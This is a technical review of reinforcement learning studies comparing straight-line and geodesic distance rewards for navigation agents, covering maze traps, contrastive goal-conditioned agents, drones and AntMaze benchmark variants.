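*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) uses neither a curriculum nor a reward. The agent tries to reach the same distant goal in every run and learns by contrastive learning. The score for reaching a state is the product of two networks' outputs, one for the current state and action and one for the state to be reached. The policy chooses actions that give the goal a high score. It is also trained to reach other states from stored runs, as in hindsight relabelling.

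They tested this on three simulated robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze. A policy that acted at random never succeeded in any of them.

| Task | Random episodes, all unsuccessful | Trials before the agent's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

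The trial counts are averages over five training runs. In all four tasks, the agent did better with the single hard goal than with a human-designed mix of easy, medium and hard goals. Liu and colleagues also trained Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns Q-values and favours varied actions, with sparse rewards, with relabelling, and with a dense reward, which in the spiral maze was based on distance to the goal. SAC rarely reached the goal in any version, even though the dense reward it earned rose during training. This is consistent with the agent getting stuck in a dead end, but SAC is also a different learning algorithm from the one used in the single-goal runs, so the reward alone may not explain the failure.

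Liu and colleagues said they couldn't explain why their agent explores so well. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* later traced this to the agent's representations, in which places become less similar to the goal if the agent doesn't find it there. After the first success, places along the successful route become more similar to the goal, so the agent repeats that route. A version that stores its representations in a table explored the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on a neural network.

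The proof that the resemblance fades assumes that the goal's representation stays fixed while this happens. That is realistic only if the explored states are far enough from the goal. In the corridor, the start and the goal have similar coordinates, so a network might shift both representations together, and the agent would keep heading for the wall. Liu and colleagues also gave an agent an unreachable goal in a maze. The agent appeared to head for the goal, then got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored.

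### Very deep networks

Most reinforcement learning uses networks with two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. They kept these networks trainable mainly with residual connections, which add the input of each block of layers to its output. The table shows how many of 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal, on average.

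| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, U4 maze | 11 | 286 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 1 | 61 |
| Ant, Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 |
| Robot arm, hard pushing task | 171 | 410 |

In the U4 maze, the ant must first walk away from its goal. The four-layer critic gave high values to places near the start, apparently because they were close to the goal in a straight line, although a wall stood in between. The 64-layer critic's values followed the route. An agent can therefore rely on straight-line distance even without a reward for it, because its input includes coordinates.

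Deeper networks helped both in collecting data and in learning from it. Wang and colleagues had one agent explore while a deep and a shallow network learned from its stored runs. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the exploring agent also used a deep network. Both learners did badly when the exploring agent used a shallow network, so even a deep learner could not make up for places that the runs had missed.

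Deep contrastive agents outperformed the other methods in 8 of 10 tasks. The exceptions were the two humanoid mazes, where SAC learned faster at first but the deep agents eventually reached a similar level. SAC did not improve with more than four layers, with or without relabelling. All of these methods used sparse rewards or none, so the comparison doesn't show how a distance reward would have performed.

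Later work suggests that the learning method matters as well as depth. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its agents spent about 800 of 1,000 steps at the goal in the ant mazes from U4 to Hardest. They had half as many layers as the contrastive agents used for comparison, and did substantially better in 7 of 12 tasks.

These results took a lot of interaction. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 to 400 million steps per task, and a physical robot running at 20 steps per second would need about 58 days for 100 million steps. *ChronoSRL* (2026) uses seven of the same tasks and limits training to 100 million steps, which it notes is less than the earlier work used for the three hardest mazes. In simulation, training on the U4 maze took 11 hours with a 64-layer network and 2 hours with a four-layer one. The first successes with a single hard goal came much sooner, after at most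 about 2 million steps if each trial was as long as the random episodes.

### Practice goals along the route

Supporters of distance rewards can reply that sparse methods often fail when every goal lies at the far end, and that many successful experiments avoid this by including easier goals. In the standard U-shaped ant maze, Wang and colleagues tested agents on the three farthest goals but trained them on nearer ones as well. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) draws each goal in its U-shaped maze from six cells with equal probability. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) spreads its training goals evenly over the valid locations in its mazes, including a new maze with episodes of 2,000 steps.

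Goals spread along the route help the agent in much the same way as a good distance reward, since it can learn each stretch by building on the one before. Placing those goals can also require the same information as computing that reward. In a maze of square cells, a designer who can list all the free cells can run a breadth-first search on them and reward geodesic distance instead.

Wang and colleagues made training harder in one test by using only starts and goals at most 3 units apart. Four-layer agents then reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units away, while 64-layer agents sometimes reached the hardest. But this test removed the far goals from training, and answering the objection requires removing the near ones.

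The single-goal experiments do that, so they are the best answer to the objection, although only one of their four original tasks was a maze. OUTPACE and the method of Pitis and colleagues offer another answer, because they take practice goals from places the agent has already visited and need no list of free cells. The objection is stronger against plain hindsight relabelling, which cannot send the agent to the edge of what it has explored. Liu and colleagues gave their distance reward only to SAC, so it remains unclear whether a distance reward would help or hurt a contrastive agent with one far goal.

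## Is the distance at fault, or the way it is paid?

An agent may get stuck at a wall because its distance measure ignores the wall, because of the formula that turns distance into reward, or for both reasons. In the mazes of Trott and colleagues, the formula seems to matter more. Agents never found the goal when the reward at the end of each episode was based on straight-line distance, but they did once that reward was modified using paired runs. In building simulators, the distance seems to matter more, because agents rewarded for geodesic progress regularly get round walls. However, neither result shows how the agents would have done with the same formula and the other distance.

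Four recent studies tried both distances. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used them as potentials in small grid worlds. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) and Gao, Shi and colleagues (*ScanDreamer*, 2026) rewarded simulated drones for getting closer to a goal. Ying, Li and colleagues (*Generalizable Collaborative Search-and-Capture in Cluttered Environments*, 2025) used potentials to train three robots to catch a moving target.

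Geodesic distance can also set the reward at the end of an episode. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a run through a maze earns up to 0.5 for ending closer to the goal than it started, measured along the free path, and up to 0.5 more for reaching the goal by a short route. In the corridor, a run that ends below the opening would earn 0.5 × 6/14 ≈ 0.21, and a run that stays at the start would earn 0. A reward equal to minus the straight-line distance would reverse this ranking, giving the two runs −6.32 and −2.

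The grid below places these experiments by distance and formula.

| Formula | Straight-line distance | Geodesic distance |
|---|---|---|
| End of episode | Trott and colleagues: 0 of 10 runs found the goal | *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*: reward for grid mazes |
| Every step | Veviurko and colleagues: results depend on the maze | Veviurko and colleagues: better overall |
| Progress | Zhang and colleagues: 0% success at 9 m/s; Gao and colleagues: 59.6% | Zhang and colleagues: 43.75% at 9 m/s; Gao and colleagues: 51.6% |
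| Potential-based | Khabibullaev and Dandekar: no clear benefit; Ying and colleagues: 84% on a medium map | Khabibullaev and Dandekar: faster learning in one of two tasks; Ying and colleagues: 98% on a medium map |
| Approach only | Khabibullaev and Dandekar: 0 of 20 runs learned | No known experiment |
| Paired runs | Trott and colleagues: 10 of 10 runs found the goal | No known experiment |

Many agents trained in building simulators were also rewarded for geodesic progress, but researchers mostly compared this reward with no distance reward. For example, *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) reports that its agent failed completely without the distance term. The penalty was only 0.0001 per step, so 500 wasted steps would subtract 0.05, while success added 2.5. The agent therefore had little reason to give up early. The failure shows that the agent needed guidance, but a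 straight-line reward might have provided enough.

### A pre-registered comparison in two grid worlds

Khabibullaev and Dandekar made the most careful comparison, publishing their conditions, measures and main statistical tests before running the experiments. In both of their 9 × 9 tasks, the agent has to cross a line with a single opening to reach the goal in the opposite corner. The line is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode without a reward. The map changes every episode.

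The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of its surroundings, while the potentials use the full map. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 160 agents with PPO for 3 million steps each, ten for every combination of task, view and reward they tried. Every 20,000 steps, they tested the current policy on 20 separate maps.

Their main measure is the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over all of training. It ranges from 0 to 1, and an agent scores higher if it learns earlier.

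| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Geodesic potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On LavaCrossing, the geodesic potential beat the straight-line one by 0.39 with the wider view (p = 0.014) and by 0.34 with the narrower view (p = 0.010), after correction for multiple comparisons. The size of the advantage is less certain, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.60 for the wider view. The geodesic potential also beat no shaping, although only borderline with the wider view (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential did not differ detectably from no shaping.

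The agents mostly failed on LavaCrossing because they didn't find the opening. With no shaping and the wider view, they often died at first, but after about 100,000 steps most failures were timeouts. In 88% of the timeouts at the end of training, the agent had not crossed the line. With the straight-line potential, 23.1% of the final test episodes ended this way, and 6.1% did with the geodesic potential.

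Both potentials made early deaths more common. The table shows the share of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps that ended in lava.

| View | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Geodesic potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 0.225 | 0.533 | 0.289 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.187 | 0.582 | 0.430 |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted this, because the formula rewards a fatal step under either potential. But deaths rose much more with the straight-line distance. Lowering the straight-line potential next to the lava did not help. With the wider view, the early death rate was 0.563, and learning was no faster.

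### How misleading was the distance?

In these tasks, the shortest route through a single opening never leads away from the goal. The agent starts at (1, 1) and has to reach (7, 7), counting columns from the left and rows from the top. Wherever the opening is, the agent can pass through it by moving only right and down. This route takes 12 moves, not counting turns, and every move reduces the straight-line distance to the goal. In the corridor, however, this distance more than triples along the only route.

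The agent can still get stuck if it misses the opening. Suppose the line runs along row 4 and the opening is in column 1. An agent that has wandered to (7, 3) is 4 units from the goal in a straight line, compared with 8.49 at the start, but it is 16 moves away instead of 12. To get back to the opening, it has to increase its straight-line distance to 7.21. These traps are mild because the agent can avoid them without moving away from the goal.

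SimpleCrossing has the same layout, a wall with one opening, and there the straight-line distance slowed some agents but trapped none. With the wider view, agents did equally well with either potential, and every run learned. With the narrower view, the straight-line potential lowered the score by 0.12 compared with no shaping (p = 0.002), but all ten runs still learned.

The large advantage of the geodesic potential on LavaCrossing must then depend partly on the lava. One plausible explanation is that the straight-line potential leads agents up to the lava away from the opening, where they die often and learn to avoid the whole line of lava. The geodesic potential penalises walking past the opening, so it leads fewer agents there. If this is right, the experiment shows that a poor distance measure is harmful near danger, but it is weaker evidence about agents that stand against a wall.

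The formula had a larger effect on SimpleCrossing. With the wider view and the same straight-line distance, agents averaged a score of 0.90 under potential-based shaping, while those under the approach-only bonus went back and forth and averaged 0.00. On LavaCrossing, the approach-only agents had the lowest early death rate, 0.077, probably because they spent their episodes looping away from the lava.

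### When the right distance still fails

On SimpleCrossing, three of the ten agents with the geodesic potential and the narrower view never learned. They looped until time ran out in almost every training episode. The other seven ended with success rates of 94% to 100%, and all ten agents with the wider view learned.

The bonus for standing still seemed a likely cause. In the failed runs, the agent received 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward per episode that timed out, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 per episode that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore raised the potential by a constant, so that standing still brought a small penalty instead. In the runs that learned, the total shaping reward was then −0.61 to −0.85 for timing out and −0.10 to −0.16 for reaching the goal. But 2 of 10 new runs still never learned, and loops were about as common as before.

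The cause remains unknown. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the critic may be unable to learn the shaped values from such a small view, or that the software's rescaling of rewards may be responsible, but they tested neither explanation.

The study is a preprint with two small tasks, and it used the same default PPO settings for every reward. Those settings include no bonus for varied actions, so some of the stuck agents might have escaped with more exploration. The loop result also comes from few runs, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar designed the follow-up test after seeing the failures. The LavaCrossing advantage is better supported because it appeared with both views, in a comparison they had planned in advance.

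### Drones rewarded for progress

Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train 1,000 simulated drones at once in 16 scenes of trees and cylinders. The policy's inputs were a depth image, the drone's motion and its position relative to the goal. For the geodesic reward, they ran Dijkstra's algorithm on each scene in advance and rewarded the drone's progress along the obstacle-free path, with a limit on the gain or loss per step. They tested the trained policies in eight new scenes, with 50 flights in each. The table shows how often the drone succeeded.

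| Target speed | Straight-line distance | Geodesic distance | Geodesic distance and safety reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 51.75% | 62.25% | 84.50% |
| 5 m/s | 35.00% | 67.75% | 94.00% |
| 7 m/s | 21.25% | 56.25% | 52.25% |
| 9 m/s | 0% | 43.75% | 37.25% |

Geodesic distance gave better results at every speed, and its advantage grew from 10.5 percentage points at 3 m/s to 43.75 at 9 m/s. At the lowest speed, however, adding a penalty for approaching obstacles too fast improved results by 22.25 points, about twice as much as switching to geodesic distance did.

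Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures with straight-line distance to local optima such as U-shaped traps. Their explanation is hard to check because their table doesn't separate crashes from flights that got stuck. A fast drone has less time to turn, and a geodesic reward favours heading for the side of an obstacle well before reaching it. Some of the geodesic reward's advantage at 9 m/s may therefore come from fewer crashes.

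The two versions may also have differed in more than how they measured distance. Zhang and colleagues give the progress formula only for the geodesic version and say that the other used straight-line distance as the navigation reward. If that version had no per-step limit, or based the reward on distance itself rather than progress, the formula changed too. They also don't report how many times they trained each version. With 400 flights per speed, the success rates are fairly precise for the policies they tested, but another training run might have produced a better or worse policy.

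Gao and colleagues found the opposite. They started from AirDreamer, a drone system that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on flights predicted by that model. When they rewarded geodesic progress instead of straight-line progress, success fell from 59.6% to 51.6%, averaged over three training runs with 1,560 test flights each.

Gao and colleagues computed the geodesic distance from a map that the drone built during the flight, with unexplored space counted as free. When the camera showed that a passage was closed, the remaining distance jumped, and the drone received a penalty for the step that revealed the wall. In this version, the policy and the learned model did not receive the map as an input, so they could not predict these jumps. Gao and colleagues suspect that this caused the drop. Once they supplied the map as an input and used it in the predicted flights, success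 rose to 90.3%.

A hidden map can't be the whole explanation, because the agents on LavaCrossing couldn't see their maps either and still learned faster with geodesic distance. But their distances came from the complete map and didn't jump during an episode. A robot without a prior map could only compute geodesic distance from a partial map, which would make the reward less reliable.

Gao and colleagues also checked the straight-line agent's flights for the trap. In 53.1% of its 527 timeouts, the drone had covered more than 20% of the straight-line distance to the goal but less than 20% of the geodesic distance, as a dead end would produce. These timeouts made up about 6% of all test flights, whereas 28.8% ended in collisions. So the trap did occur, but removing it would have prevented only a small part of this drone's failures.

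### Training on direction instead of distance

Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025), in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, used a map of the free paths without rewarding the drone for distance. Their simulator can calculate how a small change in the drone's actions would change a training error, so they adjusted the policy directly to reduce that error. Part of the error was the difference between the drone's average velocity over two seconds and a target velocity.

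The direction of the target velocity came from a *time-of-arrival map*, which gives the shortest travel time to the goal from every point. Lee and colleagues computed it by fast marching, with lower travel speeds near obstacles so that the fastest paths kept clear of them. The drone needed this map only during training.

With the map, the drone succeeded in 86% of simulated flights across 11 environments. A version trained without the map often ran out of time in concave regions, where obstacles partly enclose the drone. The drone could not gain distance reward by waiting or looping, so the reward formula can't explain these failures. They suggest that poor directions alone can trap an agent.

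But correct directions during training weren't always enough. Every system did poorly in a maze-like mine, and Lee and colleagues report that their policy has difficulty backtracking. At test time, the drone had to infer the way from its camera and a limited memory of the flight.

### Comparisons that changed more than the distance

Ying and colleagues come closest to repeating the potential-based comparison in another task. Their three robots chase a target that can move faster than they do. The potential is minus the length of the path to the target or to an intermediate goal. A* computes this path on the map each robot has built so far. The straight-line version of the potential ignores obstacles.

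| Map | Straight-line guidance | A* guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 m, used in training | 100% | 100% |
| 15 × 15 m, new | 84% | 98% |
| 20 × 20 m, new | 48% | 54% |

Each robot also receives an arrow as part of its input. The arrow points along the A* path in one version and straight at the goal in the other, even when an obstacle is in the way. The robots don't receive rewards during testing, but they still see the arrow, so the arrow alone could explain the gap on new maps. Both versions caught the target every time on the training map, but that map had only four round obstacles, which are unlikely to form a dead end.

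The reward wasn't purely potential-based either, because Ying and colleagues added a bonus for moving in the direction of the arrow, with no matching penalty for moving against it. The experiment therefore supports giving robots a planned path to follow, but it provides little evidence about whether the reward needs geodesic distance.

The maze experiments of Veviurko and colleagues have a similar problem, because the straight-line and geodesic rewards differed in sign and tuning as well as distance. For straight-line distance, they used the simulator's default reward, which is always positive. For geodesic distance, they tried seven settings, each in a positive and a negative version, and chose the best for the standard algorithms. They then trained those algorithms on the negative version, which they expected to improve exploration.

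### The missing comparisons

The clearest evidence that the formula matters comes from experiments that changed it but kept the straight-line distance. In both SimpleCrossing and the mazes of Trott and colleagues, agents went from never succeeding to learning reliably, although the paired-run method also changed which runs the agent trained on. The evidence that the choice of distance matters is more mixed. Geodesic distance helped on LavaCrossing and probably helped Zhang and colleagues' drones, but it made no difference on SimpleCrossing with the wider view and lowered agents' success in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

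One combination missing from the grid, an approach-only bonus based on geodesic distance, hardly needs an experiment. The agent in the corridor would still have a reason to loop, despite the better distance. Stepping away from the goal and back would earn 1 every two moves, or 50 in a 100-move episode, while walking directly to the goal would earn 14 for approaching and 1 for arriving.

The other empty cell, paired runs with geodesic distance, also matters less than it seems, because geodesic distance already rewards every step along the route. A more useful test would compare paired runs that use straight-line distance against an ordinary geodesic reward in the same maze, to show how much a designer gains from having a map. No such comparison appears to exist, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar list Sibling Rivalry among the methods they did not test.

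The most important gap in the grid is that no experiment compares the two distances under potential-based shaping in a severe trap, where the shortest route first leads far away from the goal. The U-shaped hallways of Trott and colleagues would suit this test because their sides can be lengthened gradually. A researcher could try both distances with five formulas (end of episode, every step, progress, potential-based and paired runs) at four side lengths, starting with one where the route never leads away from the goal. With ten training runs per combination, this would take 400 runs, or 440 with a sparse-reward comparison.

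The agents would need the same inputs, starting positions and learning algorithm, and each reward would need equal tuning. The potential would have to be zero at the end of every episode, including timeouts, and the researcher would have to record where failed runs ended. If agents rewarded using straight-line distance failed under every formula as the sides grew longer, while agents rewarded using geodesic distance kept succeeding, the distance would be at fault. If one straight-line formula kept working at every length, a designer could keep the straight-line distance and switch to that formula.

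Geodesic rewards give the agent information about hidden walls. To measure how much of the rewards' benefit comes from this information, another group of agents could receive the geodesic distance as an input but no reward for reducing it.

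## What do U-shaped and multi-room AntMaze tasks show?

AntMaze is a family of tasks in which a four-legged robot has to walk around walls to reach its goal. The tasks differ in their mazes, their rewards, and where runs start and end, so a high score shows that a method escapes distance traps only if the task contains one. In some tasks, the agent receives a misleading distance reward. In others, it receives only a sparse reward, or learns from recordings of robots that could already navigate the maze.

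### Walking and finding the way

The robot, usually called the ant, has four legs with two motorised joints each, so an action consists of eight torques. Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze*, the manual for the Gymnasium-Robotics version, lists 27 numbers that describe the torso's height and orientation, the joint angles, and the velocities. The agent also receives its own coordinates and those of the goal, but by default no information about the walls. Episodes last 500 steps (50 simulated seconds) in the early U-shaped mazes and often 1,000 steps in newer mazes.

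An ant that stands still in a maze may not have learned to walk. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe this problem in tasks without walls, where a robot only has to move forward. The robot loses reward for falling over and for using large forces, so it may settle early into staying where it is or slowly diving forward.

Their experiments also included the first ant maze, in which the agent received a reward only in the goal region. On open ground, the best algorithm scored 730 with the ant, compared with 13 for random actions. In the maze, no algorithm that they managed to run scored above 0. The algorithms also scored 0 there with the swimmer, a simpler robot without legs, so walking was not the only difficulty.

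AntMaze requires an agent to both find a route and walk, so many later methods use two policies, one that chooses a nearby point and another that moves the legs to get there. Testing different robots in similar mazes also helps separate the two difficulties. *OGBench* (2024), a collection of tasks for learning from recorded data, includes a moving point, the ant and a humanoid with 21 joints. If a method gets the point to the goal but not the ant, the problem is probably walking.

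### The main versions

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the maze most relevant to dead ends caused by distance rewards. It is a U-shaped corridor where the ant's reward at every step is minus its straight-line distance to the goal. Trott and colleagues used this maze for Sibling Rivalry, but gave the distance reward at the end of the episode and moved all the goals to the far end of the maze.

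D4RL, a 2020 collection of recorded data, added medium and large mazes with several branches and used a sparse reward. Gymnasium-Robotics adopted these tasks and lets users choose between the sparse reward and the negative straight-line distance to the goal. The package *mujoco-maze* offers a similar choice, which is easy to miss because the version number sets it. Its U-shaped ant maze has a distance-based reward in version 0 and a goal-based reward in version 1. The package also includes a four-room maze.

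The mazes in the network-depth experiments are based on JaxGCRL, a fast simulator for goal-conditioned agents. *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for learning from images, uses seven layouts of its own. One is empty, three have a single obstacle and three have several.

| Version | Layout | Reward | Starts and goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | One fixed maze | Only in the goal region | Fixed goal |
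| Nachum and colleagues | U, 24 × 24 units | Minus straight-line distance at every step | Start at one end; training goals all over the maze, test goal at the far end |
| Trott and colleagues | The same U | 1 for success, otherwise minus straight-line distance at the end | Start at one end, all goals at the other |
| D4RL | U, medium, large | Sparse, with recorded runs | Tests go from one corner to the opposite one |
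| Gymnasium-Robotics | U and two larger mazes | Sparse or minus straight-line distance | Fixed or random |
| *OGBench* | Medium, large, giant, teleport | Goal-reaching, with recorded runs | Recorded runs head for random goals; tests use several goals |
| Network-depth experiments | U-shaped and larger mazes | No distance reward | In the standard U, training goals along the route and tests on the farthest three |
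| Ortiz and colleagues | Empty, one obstacle, several obstacles | Minus shortest-path length, scaled to between −1 and 0 | Both random |

Other variants make the task harder without making the distance more misleading. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) includes a U-shaped maze with a gap so narrow that the ant barely fits, and another where a random action replaces the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Its ordinary U-shaped mazes measure 12 × 12 units, half the original length and width. This halves both the straight-line distance and the route, so the ant walks a shorter distance but the detour has the same shape.

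Even scores from different versions of the same software package may not be comparable. Farama Foundation notes that version 4 fixed a bug that could leave the sparse reward at zero when the ant reached the goal. The same release stopped the ant from starting an episode within reach of the goal.

### How deep is the trap in the U-shaped maze?

In the original code, the maze is a grid of free squares and blocks (TensorFlow, *maze_env_utils.py*, 2018). Each block is 8 units wide, and the ant starts at (0, 0) (TensorFlow, *maze_env.py*, 2018). The inner wall therefore runs from x = −4 to x = 12 and from y = 4 to y = 12. It joins the outer wall on the left, so the ant can only get round it on the right.

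The test goal is at (0, 16), straight across the wall from the start. A robot small enough to treat as a point would walk to the corner at (12, 4), along the end of the wall to (12, 12), and back to the goal:

√(12² + 4²) + 8 + √(12² + 4²) ≈ 33.3

The straight-line distance is 16, so the route is about twice as long. If the robot first walks straight towards the goal, it reaches the wall at (0, 4), where the distance is 12. To get out, it has to pass the corner at (12, 4), where the distance is almost 17. It has to walk nearly 21 units from the wall before it is less than 12 from the goal. The robot's torso can't actually touch the wall, so the real figures differ slightly.

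To get out of the trap, the robot must increase its straight-line distance to the goal by at least about 5 units. This minimum increase is the trap's depth. The U-shaped maze is a much shallower trap than the seven-column corridor, where the distance more than triples.

Even under the original reward, without discounting, an ant earns more by taking the shortest route to the goal than by waiting at the wall, as long as it walks at a steady speed and arrives before the episode ends. Its straight-line distance to the goal averages 11.8 along that route, slightly less than the 12 at the wall. The episode continues after the ant arrives, and it loses almost nothing while it stays at the goal.

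Discounting can reverse this. With γ = 0.99 per step, waiting at the wall earns more if the walk takes longer than about 215 of the 500 steps. Staying at the wall could then be the better choice for a slow ant, but a fast ant that stayed there would have failed to learn.

### A large maze with and without a trap

A larger maze isn't necessarily more misleading. Farama Foundation's *Point Maze* includes a map of the large maze, and the ant tasks use the same maps. The large maze has 46 free cells, and one version marks eight of them as possible starts and goals. The cells below are numbered by column and row, starting from 0 at the outer wall.

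Suppose an agent always moves to the neighbouring cell with the shortest straight-line distance to the goal, and stops when no neighbour is closer. If it starts at (1, 1), in one corner, and the goal is at (9, 7), near the opposite corner, it reaches the goal without entering any of the maze's dead ends. The shortest route takes 14 moves, and every move reduces the distance.

The same agent gets stuck when it starts at (2, 5) and the goal is at (4, 7). It walks into a dead end at (2, 7), where only one cell of wall separates it from the goal. The way out leads back past (1, 3) and through the middle of the maze.

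| Route | Straight-line distance | Moves on the shortest route | Distance where the agent gets stuck | Greatest distance it must accept to get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-column corridor | 2 | 14 | 2 | 6.32 |
| U-shaped maze | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Large maze, (1, 1) to (9, 7) | 10 | 14 | Never stuck | None |
| Large maze, (2, 5) to (4, 7) | 2.83 | 14 | 2 | 5 |

All distances in the table are in cells. The eight marked cells allow 56 combinations of start and goal. The agent gets stuck in 30 of them and reaches the goal in 25, and in the remaining one the outcome depends on how it breaks a tie. An average score over random starts and goals therefore mixes tasks with and without a trap.

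D4RL always tests agents on the same diagonal route, from the bottom left of the maze to the top right, according to *Planning Transformer* (2024). The paper's ants did better on this route than they would have with random goals, because they were biased towards the top right corner. In the large maze, no move on the diagonal route leads away from that corner, so the distance to the goal doesn't mislead the agent. It has to walk a long way without falling, but otherwise it needs little more than a habit of heading for the opposite corner.

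### Practice goals along the way

In Nachum and colleagues' U-shaped maze, each training episode has a new goal, drawn uniformly from the whole 24 × 24 square. This affects how often the distance reward leads the agent into the dead end.

About 56% of these goals lie in the bottom corridor, in the passage on the right or in the top right corner. An ant heading for any of these can slide along the wall and get round it without moving away from the goal. Another 22% lie inside the inner wall, where the ant can't go. Only the remaining 22%, in the top corridor directly above the wall, can trap an ant that starts at (0, 0).

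Even these goals vary in difficulty. At y = 16, the distance has to rise by 0.6 units for a goal at x = 8, by 2.4 at x = 4 and by 5 at x = 0. An agent that has learned to reach the top right corner can therefore move on to gradually harder goals without a designed curriculum.

Trott and colleagues deliberately removed this help by drawing goals only from x = −3.5 to 3.5 and y = 12.5 to 19.5, so the ant had to get all the way round before it could reach any goal. If the inner wall is where the original code puts it, the ant's distance to the goal has to rise by 2.2 to 9.2 units, depending on the goal. They write that the problem becomes considerably easier with goals all over the maze, and that a designer can't assume a real task will provide such a range.

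Sibling Rivalry's success in this version bears directly on distance traps, because every goal was behind the wall and the reward was misleading.

### What HIRO's success shows

Nachum and colleagues built their maze to test HIRO, a method with two policies. The upper policy regularly sets a target for the ant's position and posture, and the lower policy receives a reward for getting close to it. Both learn from stored experience. After 10 million steps, HIRO reached the far end of the U in 99% of tests, averaged over ten training runs. A single policy trained on the same reward made almost no progress.

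HIRO evidently learned to get around the wall with a straight-line distance reward, but the practice goals may explain much of its success. Those goals weren't enough for SNN4HRL, which first learns a set of walking skills and then learns when to use each one. It scored 0 in the same maze. Nachum and colleagues tried it with sparse and distance rewards, but the distance reward brought little improvement because the policy often settled quickly in a local optimum.

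The distance reward seems to have helped HIRO more than it hurt. In *Mapping State Space using Landmarks for Universal Goal Reaching* (2019), HIRO never reached the goal of a 24 × 24 ant maze within 2 million steps with only a sparse reward. With a distance reward, it could learn to reach distant goals, though later than a method that planned routes over remembered places. That method also reached the goal early in training with the sparse reward, so it did not need the distance reward.

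A second task, Ant Push, provides stronger evidence for HIRO. The goal is the same in every episode, and the reward is again minus the straight-line distance to it. A movable block stands between the ant and the goal. If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block into the only passage. A point-sized robot could get within about 7 units of the goal this way, but it would block the route for the rest of the episode. To reach the goal, the ant must first go around to the left and push the block aside.

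HIRO succeeded in 92% of tests on this task and 66% on Ant Fall, where the ant must push a block into a chasm and walk across it. Neither task has easier practice goals, so HIRO can escape at least some traps without them. This is plausibly because the upper policy explores by varying its targets, which moves the ant farther than random joint movements would.

Two-level control alone can't explain the success, because the ants that Trott and colleagues trained with the plain distance reward also had two policies and still failed. But their upper policy learned with PPO, using only new runs, and received its reward at the end of the episode. Their ants also had to get within 1 unit of the goal to succeed, instead of 5. No published experiment appears to change these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which of them caused the different results.

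An agent can also solve a maze by memorising one route through it. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) checks for this by training in one maze and testing with the start and goal swapped, or with the maze mirrored or rotated 90 degrees. In the paper's more complex training maze, HIRO reached a 68% success rate after 10 million steps. HAC, which also trains several layers of policies and uses hindsight relabelling, failed to learn that maze at all.

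### Recorded data already contain the way round

D4RL and *OGBench* mainly test *offline* learning, in which an agent learns from recorded runs without collecting its own. In the corridor, an agent that settled at the wall stopped collecting the experience it needed to get out. An offline agent can't limit its training data this way, because somebody else chose where the robot went in the recorded runs.

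Those recordings usually come from a robot that could already navigate. *Navigation with QPHIL* (2024) explains that the designers laid out paths on the maze's grid and had a trained policy follow them. Each dataset contains 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps. According to *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the *OGBench* recordings come from a noisy expert that walked to one random goal after another. The expert's runs in the giant maze last 2,000 steps.

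The main difficulty in such tasks is often *stitching*, or joining parts of different runs into a route that no single run covers. *Planning Transformer* presents D4RL's ant mazes as a test of stitching, but *OGBench* argues that they don't challenge an agent's ability to stitch, and offers more varied mazes and data.

The type of data affects how much stitching an agent needs. In D4RL's U-shaped maze, the basic dataset uses a fixed start and goal, so it may contain complete examples of the route. For the larger mazes, *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) describes "diverse" datasets with random starts and goals and "play" datasets that lead through hand-picked places. Its own method starts with a policy trained on such data, so the agent has already learned from examples of the way round before it collects new experience in the maze and continues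 to learn.

These tasks also contain no deceptive reward, since the ant gets 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. An offline agent may still make a related mistake if its network treats two places with similar coordinates as close when a wall separates them. Success in these mazes can therefore show that a method has learned distances that account for walls, but not that it would have escaped a dead end while being rewarded for staying there.

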